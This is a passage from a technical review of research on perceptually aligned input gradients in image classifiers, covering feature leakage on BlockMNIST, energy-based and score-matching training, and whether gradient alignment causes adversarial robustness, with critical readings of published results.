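Alignment rose because training with noise made the classifier almost stop using the vertical coordinate. That coordinate is as informative as the horizontal one on clean data, but it varies over such a small distance that noise obscures it. A classifier trained with noise is more accurate under attack and less accurate on clean data, and its high tangent fraction does not show that it has learned more about the data.

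Each row is Bayes-optimal for data with that amount of noise. The top row is preferable for clean inputs and the last row for noisy ones, so the ideal gradient depends on which images a classifier will be given. Fine texture in photographs could be a cue of this kind.

### Do networks ignore a distractor?

The other half of the theorem, that an ideal gradient vanishes on the distractor, is easier to test because a researcher can add a distractor to the images. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset for this test, called BlockMNIST. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square with diagonal lines that is unrelated to the label.

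Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks did not need it. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. Shah and colleagues also counted how many of the largest gradient entries fell in the null block. The share was much smaller for the robust networks, though they published this result only as a graph. The pattern held for two other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

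They attribute the result to feature leakage, in which a gradient also highlights places where other images have their informative features. To test this, they made a version in which the digit was always on top. Standard gradients then highlighted only the digit. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom, which shows that these networks had learned to detect digits only in the top block. A network trained on the mixed version needs to detect digits in both positions, so its output can react to a small digit-like change in the null block.

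This also bears on whether noisy gradients are left over from the starting weights. On four ordinary image datasets, Shah and colleagues found that gradient values before and after standard training were uncorrelated and that the later values were at least ten times larger, so training produced most of the gradient in these networks.

Shah and colleagues analyse leakage mathematically on a simplified dataset. In its smallest version, each input has ten entries. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five entries always equals the label, and the gradient of this sum is equally large at all five. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer has a largest-margin solution whose gradient has the same pattern. The margin is the smallest score in favour of the correct label over all the data. Known results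 imply that training leads to a largest-margin solution if it converges.

An adversary can reduce the sum to zero by shifting each of the five entries by 0.2 against the label. A network that responds only to entries above a certain size can withstand larger shifts. In the experiment, networks adversarially trained with shifts of up to 0.35 highlighted only the entry that contained the label.

Shah and colleagues could not derive the robust solution, so they conjecture a formula for shifts close to 0.5. This formula cannot be optimal there. With five informative entries, its worst-case margin is negative for any shift above 0.4, while the same design with a higher threshold keeps a positive margin up to 0.5. Raising the threshold does not affect their main point, because both versions have a gradient only at the entry with the label.

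They do not compare either network with a Bayes-optimal classifier, but the dataset is simple enough to do so. Adding a little normal noise to every entry makes the true probabilities well defined everywhere. Suppose the first entry is 1 and the rest are 0:

| Classifier | Gradient at the entry with the label | Gradient at each of the other four informative entries | Share of squared length at the entry with the label |
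|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (largest margin) | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Bayes-optimal, with slight noise | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Robust (conjectured) | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The ideal gradient leaks too, though much less than the standard one. If the label were −1, the most likely explanation would be that noise had hidden a −1 in one of the other four entries. Raising any of those entries makes this explanation less likely, so it increases the odds of +1. By the definition of Srinivas and colleagues, these four entries are distractors for this input, and the gradient on them should be zero. In their cancellation argument, they overlook that the position of the signal can be uncertain. In BlockMNIST the ideal gradient probably leaks less, because turning a 0 into a 1 is a smaller change than replacing both blocks.

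Srinivas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with noise instead of gradient maps. They randomly placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and trained two ResNet-18 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how much the output changed. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. This is compatible with the BlockMNIST result, since a gradient can be visible on a distractor and still be larger on the digit.

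They count the result as evidence that robust gradients lie on the signal manifold. It supports the part of that claim about which pixels matter. But adding random noise to a digit mostly moves the image away from the surface of plausible digits, so a strong response to such noise does not show that the gradient runs along that surface.

Photographs have no known distractor, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test. They kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the k% of pixels with the *smallest* gradients and compared the two accuracies. For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever k was below about 40%. With robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave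 higher accuracy.

Three other convolutional architectures showed the same contrast. With 20% of the pixels kept, the advantage of the large-gradient pixels was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for standard networks, compared with roughly 15 for adversarially trained ones. But some of the advantage may come from the mask, because the new network's input also shows which pixels remain. If a robust gradient traces an object's outline, the shape of the mask could reveal the class even without the pixel values.

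### Do real image classes share a surface?

Bordt and colleagues generated their digits with a single decoder, so all classes lie on one surface. Any small, uniform noise around that surface is the same for every class, so the ideal gradient is nearly tangent to the surface. Adversarial training increases the tangent fraction on these data, which brings the gradients closer to the ideal, at least in this respect.

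Real image classes may be arranged differently. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested whether different classes form separate pieces. A generator that maps random codes continuously to images cannot leave a true gap between two kinds of image, because a path between their codes always produces a path of images. If the data have gaps, several generators, one for each piece, should do better than a single generator. They compared a single autoencoder with one autoencoder per class, using the same total computation. As a control, they split the images into random groups. These are the Fréchet Inception Distances, where lower is better:

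| Dataset | One model | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Results on three datasets support the idea that classes are separate. On SVHN, random groups did better than classes, and the result for classes varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-100, training by class was much worse, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because each class has too few images. Using groups from a clustering algorithm lowered the CIFAR-100 distance to 134.3, so the dataset may have gaps that do not follow its class labels.

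The evidence is indirect, because separate models could also do better if images between the classes were rare rather than absent. Even if there were no such images, that would not determine whether the ideal gradient points along the data. For example, two separate segments of a straight line are disconnected, but the direction from one to the other still lies along the line.

Differences in dimension between classes are harder to reconcile with a shared surface. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class from distances between neighbouring images and found wide variation within every dataset except SVHN. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* reports estimates for MNIST ranging from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. The absolute numbers are uncertain, since neighbour-based estimates for MNIST as a whole are only 13 to 14, and the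 same estimators gave less than 40 for artificial images with a known dimension of 100. Still, both methods give different estimates for different classes. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites Brown and colleagues as the evidence for separate class manifolds.

If 9s vary in a direction in which 1s do not, only the score of the 1s contains a strong pull in that direction, so the difference between the two scores keeps most of that pull. For real images, the ideal gradient at low noise may therefore have a large component perpendicular to at least one class's surface.

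Such a gradient need not look like static. At low noise, the denoiser for each class returns the nearest clean image of that class, so with two classes the ideal log-odds gradient is approximately

(nearest image of class 1 − nearest image of class 2) / σ².

At a real 3, the gradient for "3 rather than 8" is then proportional to the 3 minus the nearest 8. It shows the strokes you would have to erase from that 8 to get the 3, and people would probably recognise them. Its tangent fraction depends on the surface used to measure it. The gradient may be nearly perpendicular to a surface of 3s alone, yet lie mostly along a surface that a generative model fits to all digits and that connects the 3s to the 8s.

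## Why do energy-based and score-matching models have aligned gradients?

For a perfect classifier, the gradient of a class's log-probability is the score of that class minus the score of all images together. We can read the logits of any softmax classifier as giving estimates of both scores. Energy-based training and score matching compare these estimates with the data, while ordinary training does not.

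### The density inside a softmax classifier

Any density that is positive everywhere has the form exp(−E(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy of x and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, apply this form to a classifier. If f_y(x) is the logit of class y, they define a joint density of images and labels as

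p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Summing over the labels gives a density of images:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

The energy of an image is therefore the negative log-sum-exp of its logits, E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)). Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax, so the class probabilities stay the same. The result is a joint energy-based model.

Nobody can compute Z for images, because it is an integral over all possible pixel arrays. But Z does not depend on x, so it disappears from the gradient:

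∇log p(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ∇f_y(x).

The implied score is the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients. For the two-pixel classifier with logits 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ + 2, this average is (2, 0) at the mid-grey image. Following it brightens the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged, although both pixels are equal in every real image in this example. The formula gives every classifier a density, but that density may be nothing like the data's.

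Each logit gradient is the sum of two parts:

∇f_y(x) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x).

Ordinary training fits only the probabilities p(y|x), so any agreement between the gradient of the model's log p(x) and the true score is a by-product. Fitting p(x) as well makes this agreement part of the training goal.

### One set of predictions, many densities

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret described, leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies p(x) by exp(g(x)), up to a new normalizing constant Z. Choosing g therefore amounts to choosing a density, and the labels do not constrain that choice.

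Suppose again that two equally likely classes lie along the horizontal axis, with means of 1 and −1, a horizontal standard deviation of 1 and a thickness of 0.1. The correct log-odds are 2x₁. All three classifiers in this table give exactly these log-odds, and the gradients are those at the point (0.5, 0.1):

| Logits of the two classes | Gradient of the first logit | Implied score of all images | Gradient of the first class's log-probability |
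|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and −x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.46, 0) | (0.54, 0) |
| The same, with −x₁²/2 − 50x₂² added to both | (0.5, −10) | (−0.04, −10) | (0.54, 0) |
| The same, with 50x₂² added to both | (1, 10) | (0.46, 10) | (0.54, 0) |

Each classifier gives the first class a probability of 73% at this point. The second implies the true density of the data. The third implies that images become more probable farther from the data, yet its cross-entropy loss is the same.

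The first logit's gradient has a tangent fraction of 1 in the top row, 0.05 in the middle and 0.10 at the bottom. The middle row's classifier has the correct density but the lowest tangent fraction, because slightly off the data the true score points mostly back towards the data. So a model that matches the score perfectly, and is therefore score-aligned by construction, need not be tangent-aligned at noisy images.

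Srinivas and Fleuret apply their analysis to two common ways of interpreting networks. Searching for the image that maximises a class's logit finds a peak of the implied density for that class. Deleting pixels and recording how far the logit falls measures the ratio of two implied densities. Both results can change while every prediction stays the same, so they recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy, rather than changes in the logit, when deleting pixels.

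### Training the density

Grathwohl and colleagues use the freedom in the logits to fit a density. They maximise log p(x, y), which splits into log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary classifier training. For the second, the derivative with respect to the weights θ is

∂log p(x)/∂θ = E[∂E(x′)/∂θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ,

where the average is over images x′ drawn from the model's own density. Following this derivative lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model considers probable. If the two kinds of image have the same distribution, the effects cancel on average.

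The difficult part is drawing the images x′. The training procedure repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images, add slight noise and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. Take starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples. In 5% of cases, start from uniform noise instead.
3. Move each starting image 20 times along the gradient of the log-sum-exp, adding a little Gaussian noise each time.
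4. Update the weights so that the cross-entropy falls, the log-sum-exp rises at the real images and the log-sum-exp falls at the samples.
5. Return the samples to the buffer.

Generating images after training means repeating the third step with the weights fixed.

This procedure aligns the implied score with the data. If the input gradient leads from noise to a static-like pattern with a high log-sum-exp, the sampler reaches that pattern and the next update lowers its log-sum-exp. These corrections continue until the gradient leads to images that resemble the training set. Where the network is confident, the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients almost equals the predicted class's logit gradient, so the procedure shapes that gradient too.

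The sampler is only approximate. At this step size, a correct sampler would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would drown out the gradient, but Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01. Their sampler therefore behaves much like plain gradient ascent, which is the method used to generate images from robust classifiers.

On CIFAR-10, the joint model reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Most of the difference came from leaving out batch normalisation, layers that rescale activations using the other images in the batch. Removing these layers alone lowered the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%. The way the objective was split had a much larger effect. When the same group trained on log p(x|y) instead, so that the approximate sampler also affected the classification, accuracy was only 30.1%.

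The samples had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.4, compared with about 25 for two models built only to generate images. The reported Inception Score of 8.76 covers only the 10% of samples that the model classified most confidently. Without this selection, the score was about 7.8. The score also depends on the code used to compute it, and a second implementation gave 7.13 instead of 8.76.

The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars, and within a class, centred objects on white backgrounds tended to have higher density. Samples that had spent little time in the buffer nearly always looked like frogs, while old ones looked like cars, whereas a correct sampler would eventually produce every class in the right proportion. The gradients can therefore lead to recognisable objects even though the density is inaccurate.

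Training also regularly diverged. When it did, the group restarted it from a saved copy with a new random seed, lowered the learning rate, or doubled the number of sampling steps. Without the buffer, they needed at least 80 sampling steps per update, and those runs still diverged late in training. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier.

### What the density term does not control

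The density term depends only on the log-sum-exp of the logits. In a network flexible enough to represent any function, it would not affect the class probabilities or their gradients, but in the experiments it did.

Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the image to raise the predicted probability of "car" until it exceeded 90%. With a standard network, the result was still unstructured noise. An adversarially trained network produced somewhat structured but unrealistic images, and the joint model produced parts of cars and other natural features. Adding the same function g to every logit does not change this probability, so the freedom to choose g cannot explain the difference between the models.

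In a joint model, the alignment of the implied score is built in. The probability gradient probably improves because the same weights produce both the density and the class probabilities, so the model can also use features that help tell real images from samples to tell classes apart. The evidence for this improvement is a small set of pictures, so its size is unknown.

### Matching the score without sampling

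Score matching fits the implied score directly, by minimising its average squared distance from the true score. The true score is unknown, but Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that integration by parts removes it from the objective. For a class logit f, what remains is the average over real images of

½‖∇f‖² + the sum of the second derivatives of f,

plus a constant that does not depend on the network.

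Suppose a single pixel's values have mean 0 and variance v, and the logit is −ax²/2. The gradient is −ax and the second derivative is −a, so the objective is ½a²v − a. Its minimum is at a = 1/v, the correct value for a normal distribution. Minimizing the squared-gradient term alone would give a = 0, a flat density, but the second-derivative term makes the logit peak where the data are.

If the data do not vary in some direction, v is zero there and the best a is infinite. Srinivas and Fleuret encountered a related problem with finite training sets, where the model can place an infinitely narrow spike on each training image. They added a small penalty, μ times the square of the second-derivative sum. In the one-pixel example with v = 0, this moves the minimum to a = 1/(2μ), so the penalty, rather than the data, determines how steeply the density falls.

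Second derivatives of a large network take a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimate their sum as 2/σ² times the average change in the logit when small noise is added to the image. This needs only one extra evaluation of the network. Score matching can then be interpreted as training the correct class's logit to fall when the image becomes noisy. Reversing the sign gives "anti-score-matching", which makes the logit rise, up to a fixed limit.

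One experiment used four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network generated images by starting from random inputs and changing them to raise one class's logit. A separately trained classifier then labeled each image to check whether it matched the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images identified correctly |
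|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Anti-score-matching lowered accuracy by about 3 points but made most of the generated images unidentifiable. Its gradient maps were also the noisiest of the four. This shows that the freedom in the logits allows a real network's logit gradients to get much worse with little change in accuracy. The results support Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis that gradients look more structured when the implied density is closer to that of the data.

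The last row is harder to reconcile with their hypothesis, because the gradient-norm penalty did better than score matching despite having no term that fits a density. In a later search over 20 settings, the best score-matched network reached 85.6% on the same test, with 75.4% accuracy on real images. But results in that search ranged from 1% to 86%, and comparing the best of 20 networks with one penalised network favours score matching. The experiment doesn't settle which method is better, but it shows that gradients can lead to identifiable images without explicit score matching, although none looked realistic.

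One reason may be that a penalty on logit gradients also restricts the shared function g. In the earlier example, the logit gradient (1, 10) has a squared length of 101, compared with 1 for (1, 0), so the penalty strongly favours (1, 0). This removes the false density that rises away from the data, but it does not produce the true density, which requires the gradient (0.5, −10).

Srinivas and Fleuret also conjecture that ordinary training accidentally aligns the implied density with the data, and that this explains the structure in standard gradients. One of their own measurements counts against the conjecture. The standard network's implied density was higher, on average, for images with added noise than for the real images. The density therefore does not peak at the data, though some components of the gradient along the data could still be right.

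They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value and measured the accuracy of the *standard* network. The standard network could do without the pixels chosen using gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks, and it lost less accuracy than when its own gradients were used. Those gradients come from other networks, so they presumably work by showing where the informative parts of the photograph are.

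### How close is adversarial training to energy-based training?

Neither the penalty nor adversarial training contains an explicit density model. But Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adversarial training and energy-based training follow the same basic procedure. Both use gradients to find an input that strongly activates some output, then change the weights to reduce that activation.

Part of the correspondence is exact. Writing E(x, y) for −f_y(x), the cross-entropy loss is a difference of two energies:

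−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is ∇log p(x) − ∇f_y(x). An attack that increases the loss therefore moves the image along the sampler's direction, ∇log p(x), minus the gradient of the correct logit. The weight update then lowers the loss at the perturbed image, and the −E(x) term in that loss raises the image's energy, as energy-based training does to its samples.

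The update also contains the term E(x, y), which raises the correct logit and so pulls the image's energy down. To see which term wins, treat the logits at the perturbed image as free to move. One small gradient step changes their log-sum-exp in proportion to

p_y − Σ_k p_k²,

where p_k is the probability of class k and y is the correct class. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, this equals (1 − p)(2p − 1). If the attack has succeeded and p = 0.2, the value is −0.48 and the energy rises. If the network still classifies the image correctly with p = 0.8, the value is 0.12 and the energy falls. Perturbed images thus play the part of samples only when the attack works. With more than two classes, misclassification is necessary but not always sufficient.

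A larger difference is that adversarial training with cross-entropy places no constraint on p(x), because adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes neither the attack nor the loss. This training can directly shape only the gradients of class probabilities, so the high tangent fractions that Bordt and colleagues found in a robust network's *logit* gradients must come partly from the architecture and the optimiser.

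An adversarial attack stays within a set distance of a real image, while an energy-based sampler can start from noise and move anywhere in pixel space. Adversarial training therefore constrains the network only near real images. This fits the "car" experiment, in which the adversarially trained network assigned high confidence to unrealistic images.

Pang and colleagues compare adversarial training with score matching instead. They describe the gradient alignment in their analysis as analogous to score matching but not identical, because p(y|x) is not a density over images and does not integrate to 1. They also split the log-probability gradients of an adversarially trained ImageNet network into ∇log p(x, y) and −∇log p(x), and see the outlines of objects in the pixels with the largest derivatives. However, the predictions determine only the sum of these two parts, so a different g would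 change both parts without changing any predicted probability.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantified the resemblance in *Your Classifier Can Do More* by measuring how much an attack changes an image's energy. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 10.2 for a standard network, 5.9 for the original joint model and 1.5 for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under attack was 0.06%, 7% and 55% respectively. From this pattern, they concluded that bringing the energies of clean and attacked images closer together improves robustness.

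The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Halving all the logits halves every energy change without changing any predicted label, and adding a suitable function g(x) to every logit can make the energy changes larger or smaller without changing any probability. A robust network often has stable logits, so a small energy change may be a consequence of robustness.

### One network for accuracy, robustness and generation

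Jiang and colleagues use the resemblance to design a training method called EB-JDAT, whose loss has three terms. The first uses samples to fit the density of real images, as in the original joint model. The second brings the energies of clean and attacked images together, using attacks that search for high-energy images near each clean image. The third is a cross-entropy loss for robust classification.

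The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing robustness. JEAT adds adversarial images when training a joint model. WEAT, published by Mirza and colleagues in 2024, recasts an existing adversarial training method in terms of energies.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original joint model | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
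| Strongest later joint model | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 28.4% | 38.2 |
| WEAT | 83.4% | 49.0% | 30.7 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

EB-JDAT has the best robustness in the table and still generates better images than the original joint model. But the image scores depend heavily on where sampling starts, so a good score can reflect the starting images as well as the gradients. WEAT's distance rose from 30.7 to 177.9 when Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of starting images as their own method.

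Removing terms one at a time gives the most useful evidence about the resemblance. With only the robust classification loss, the distance was 173.5 and training collapsed after 41 epochs. Adding the term for attacked images lowered the distance to 42.6 and prevented the collapse. Adding ordinary samples as well lowered it only to 39.7. Images found by attacks near real photographs thus largely replaced the samples used in energy-based training.

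The exact training method is unclear because the stated objective and the published update rule treat attacked images in opposite ways. The objective lowers their energy towards that of clean images. The update rule has the same form as the rule for ordinary samples, and if that rule is to lower the energy of real images, the rule for attacked images must raise their energy.

The robustness figures also need an independent check. In the version used for this comparison, robust classification alone gave 63.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the two energy terms together added less than 2 points. The best of nine conventional adversarial training methods in the same paper reached 55.5%, so most of the advantage must come from something other than the energy terms, in either the training or the evaluation.

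### Between classifying images and modelling them

The original joint model gives equal weight to its density and classification terms. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, vary the balance and compare the resulting networks with people. They maximise

α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x),

averaged over the data, where c rescales the first term so that both terms affect the weights at a similar strength. With α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and with α = 1 it learns only to model images. They trained 11 networks with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keeping the architecture and data fixed within each sweep.

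They compared the networks with people on six tests:

| Test | α of the network closest to people |
|---|---|
| Which image regions help to identify an object | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| Which altered images people misclassify | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the label | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How people's labels vary for ambiguous images | 0.8 |

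The best network was never at either end of the range of α, but this alone is weak evidence. If chance picked the best of 11 networks on each test, all six winners would fall between the ends about 30% of the time. The network with α = 1 is also trained without labels, so it could not win tests that depend on its classifications. Trends across many values of α are better evidence. The networks relied more on shape as α increased, and the best mixed networks chose shape over texture in nearly 70% of images where the two conflicted, compared with about 96% for people.

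Chang Ortega and colleagues tested the implied score directly. They took images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and moved them along this score, the gradient of log p(x), with some noise. Networks with α of at least 0.3 were then more likely to label the images by shape. The procedure had almost no effect at α = 0, where the classifier has no density training but still has an implied score, as every softmax network does.

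The image-region test compares maps of what each network relies on with maps of where people clicked to mark informative parts of an object. With α = 0, the network's maps were diffuse and fragmented. They became concentrated on the object at 0.3 and lost focus again at higher values. The ImageNet networks took codes from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder as input instead of pixels, so these maps are not simply the pixel gradients of a classifier. Still, the decline at high α is a reason to distinguish score alignment from perceptual alignment. A density term trains the gradient to show what makes an image probable, including the background, whereas people marked only what identifies the object.

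## Does training a network to have aligned gradients make it robust?

Adversarial and energy-based training change a network's outputs as well as its gradients, so neither can show whether aligned gradients cause robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers for alignment directly. For an image x with label y, their loss is

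cross-entropy(x, y) + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))],

where f_c is the logit of class c, g_c(x) is a target vector for that class, and λ sets the weight of the alignment term. The cosine ignores length, so this term does not directly penalise long gradients. The classifier never trains on adversarial or noisy images.

Nobody knows the correct gradients for photographs, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. In the first three, the target gradient for class c points from the image x towards a representative r_c of that class, so g_c(x) = r_c − x.

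- One image: r_c is a single arbitrary training image of class c, the same for every x.
- Class mean: r_c is the average of the training images of class c.
- Nearest neighbour: r_c is the image of class c closest to x in pixel values, out of a limited sample.
- Score difference: g_c(x) is the score of class c minus the score of all images, which equals the ideal classifier's gradient. Both scores come from a diffusion model at a medium noise level.

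The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to each other. AutoAttack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, or about 0.009 per color value if spread evenly.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
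| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 79.0% | 13.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 13.9% |
| Score difference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

Every target made the ResNet-18 much more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. On the transformer, score differences beat adversarial training by 18 points and raised clean accuracy above the standard network's. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the alignment term helps a flexible network avoid overfitting a small dataset. The diffusion model also supplies ten target vectors for each image, which contain far more information than a label.

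The gains were smaller against attacks that can change every value by up to 8/255. The ResNet-18 reached 24.0% with score differences and 7.5% to 13.5% with the other targets, while a network adversarially trained against this kind of attack reached 37.6%.

On a ResNet-18, the comparison most favoured score differences on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images. The network trained with score differences reached 74.8% accuracy on clean images and 66.0% under attack, while the adversarially trained network reached 55.0% and 46.0%. Most of the 20-point lead under attack comes from better classification of clean images, because the attack left similar shares of each network's correct classifications unchanged (88% and 84%).

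Ganz and colleagues also increased λ step by step. The networks became more robust, and following their gradients produced more convincing features of the target class. We would expect this if alignment caused robustness, but a larger λ also strengthens any other effect the added term has, such as on the length or smoothness of the gradients. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye, so the experiment does not relate robustness to a measured amount of alignment.

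Their adversarially trained baselines were weak. In late 2020 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 88.7% clean accuracy and 67.7% under the same attack, the latter about 7 points above the baseline in the table. A weak baseline also affects their claim that alignment improves existing methods. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the 8/255 attack from 43.5% to 45.8%, but RobustBench listed the original TRADES network at 53.1%, with the same architecture and an almost identical attack limit.

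### How could the direction of a gradient affect robustness?

Suppose the correct logit leads another logit by m, and m varies linearly near the image. The nearest point where the two logits tie is then at a distance of

m / ‖∇m‖.

This distance depends on the gradient's length but not on its direction, so alignment can increase it only by making the gradient shorter relative to the lead. In a nonlinear network, alignment could also help by making the gradient change less near the image.

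The two-pixel world shows how alignment can shorten a gradient. The table repeats the two earlier classifiers, which agree on every uniform image, and adds a third in the middle row. All three have a constant dark logit of 2.

| Light logit | Gradient length | Tangent fraction | Distance from (0.6, 0.6) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 2.8 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 6x₁ − 2x₂ | 6.3 | 0.45 | 0.063 |
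| 10x₁ − 6x₂ | 11.7 | 0.24 | 0.034 |

All three gradients have the same tangent part, (2, 2), so the distance to the boundary is proportional to the tangent fraction. In this linear case, tangent alignment does produce robustness.

It also shows that a smooth, consistent gradient field does not guarantee robustness. If the alignment target were (3, −1) at every image, training would produce the gradient in the middle row. That gradient matches its target perfectly and never varies, but the boundary is less than half as far away as in the top row. A good target needs a large component in the directions in which the label changes. A random target in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with any such direction, so a linear classifier that matched it would need a gradient about 55 times as long as one pointing in that direction.

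### Do the targets have to follow the data?

Ganz and colleagues include a toy experiment in which the targets do follow the data exactly. All points lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, in clusters that alternate between two classes, so the direction to the nearest neighbour is always along the line. Under an attack too small to move a point to the other class's clusters, a small network trained with these targets kept 75.5% accuracy, while a standard network's accuracy fell to zero.

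Averaging a photograph of a dog with one of a ship gives a double exposure rather than a realistic photograph, so the difference between the two need not be a tangent direction. On a smooth surface, the direction to a nearby point is usually closer to tangent than the direction to a distant one. If tangent alignment explained the results, the nearest neighbour should therefore be the best of the three representatives, but on the ResNet-18 it was the worst. This is weak evidence, because the differences in results are small and even the nearest photographs may be far apart in pixel space.

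The shape of the targets suggests another explanation. With one image or a class mean, r_c − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r_c‖². If each logit equalled this function, the difference between two logits would be

(r₁ − r₂)·x + constant,

which has the same gradient everywhere. These targets therefore encourage a network whose decisions vary smoothly, whichever images serve as representatives. The nearest-neighbour target lacks this property because it jumps whenever a different neighbour becomes the closest. But even an arbitrary ship and an arbitrary dog may differ in ways typical of their classes, such as blue water in the background, so the one-image experiment does not separate smoothness from content.

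On the transformer, the three representative targets gave only 14% to 15% robust accuracy, while score differences gave 61%. This gap may not be due only to the targets' content, because the weight of the alignment term, λ, also differed. Ganz and colleagues chose the best λ separately for each target, and it was 30 times higher for score differences (3) than for the representatives (0.1). The representatives also barely lowered the transformer's clean accuracy, which suggests that they had little influence on the model.

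*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) comes closer to a control. The researchers aligned logit gradients with a map of the image's edges, computed from local changes in brightness. The map is the same for every class, so it contains no information about what would turn a dog into a cat. They fine-tuned a large transformer on full-size ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The last two columns give the correlation between log edge strength and log gradient size at each pixel.

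| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Logit gradient and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

A target without class content thus gave about 60% of adversarial training's robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The other rows are stronger evidence for the importance of gradient length than of direction, because penalising only the length of the loss gradient gave 92% of adversarial training's robustness.

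The edge-aligned network also has the highest correlation for logit gradients but is the least robust of the three robust networks. This may be because adding the same function to every logit can turn all their gradients towards the edges without making the network more robust. Adding it would not affect the loss gradient, whose correlation with the edges is indeed lower. Aligning the loss gradient itself would avoid this problem, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that they could not get good results that way.

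The representative targets have the same loophole, because every r_c − x contains the same −x. If an image and a representative have equal length and are uncorrelated, −x alone has a cosine of 0.71 with the target. Exact score differences do not have this loophole, because their probability-weighted average over the classes is zero, so no single vector can point towards all of them. This might be one reason the exact score differences worked better.

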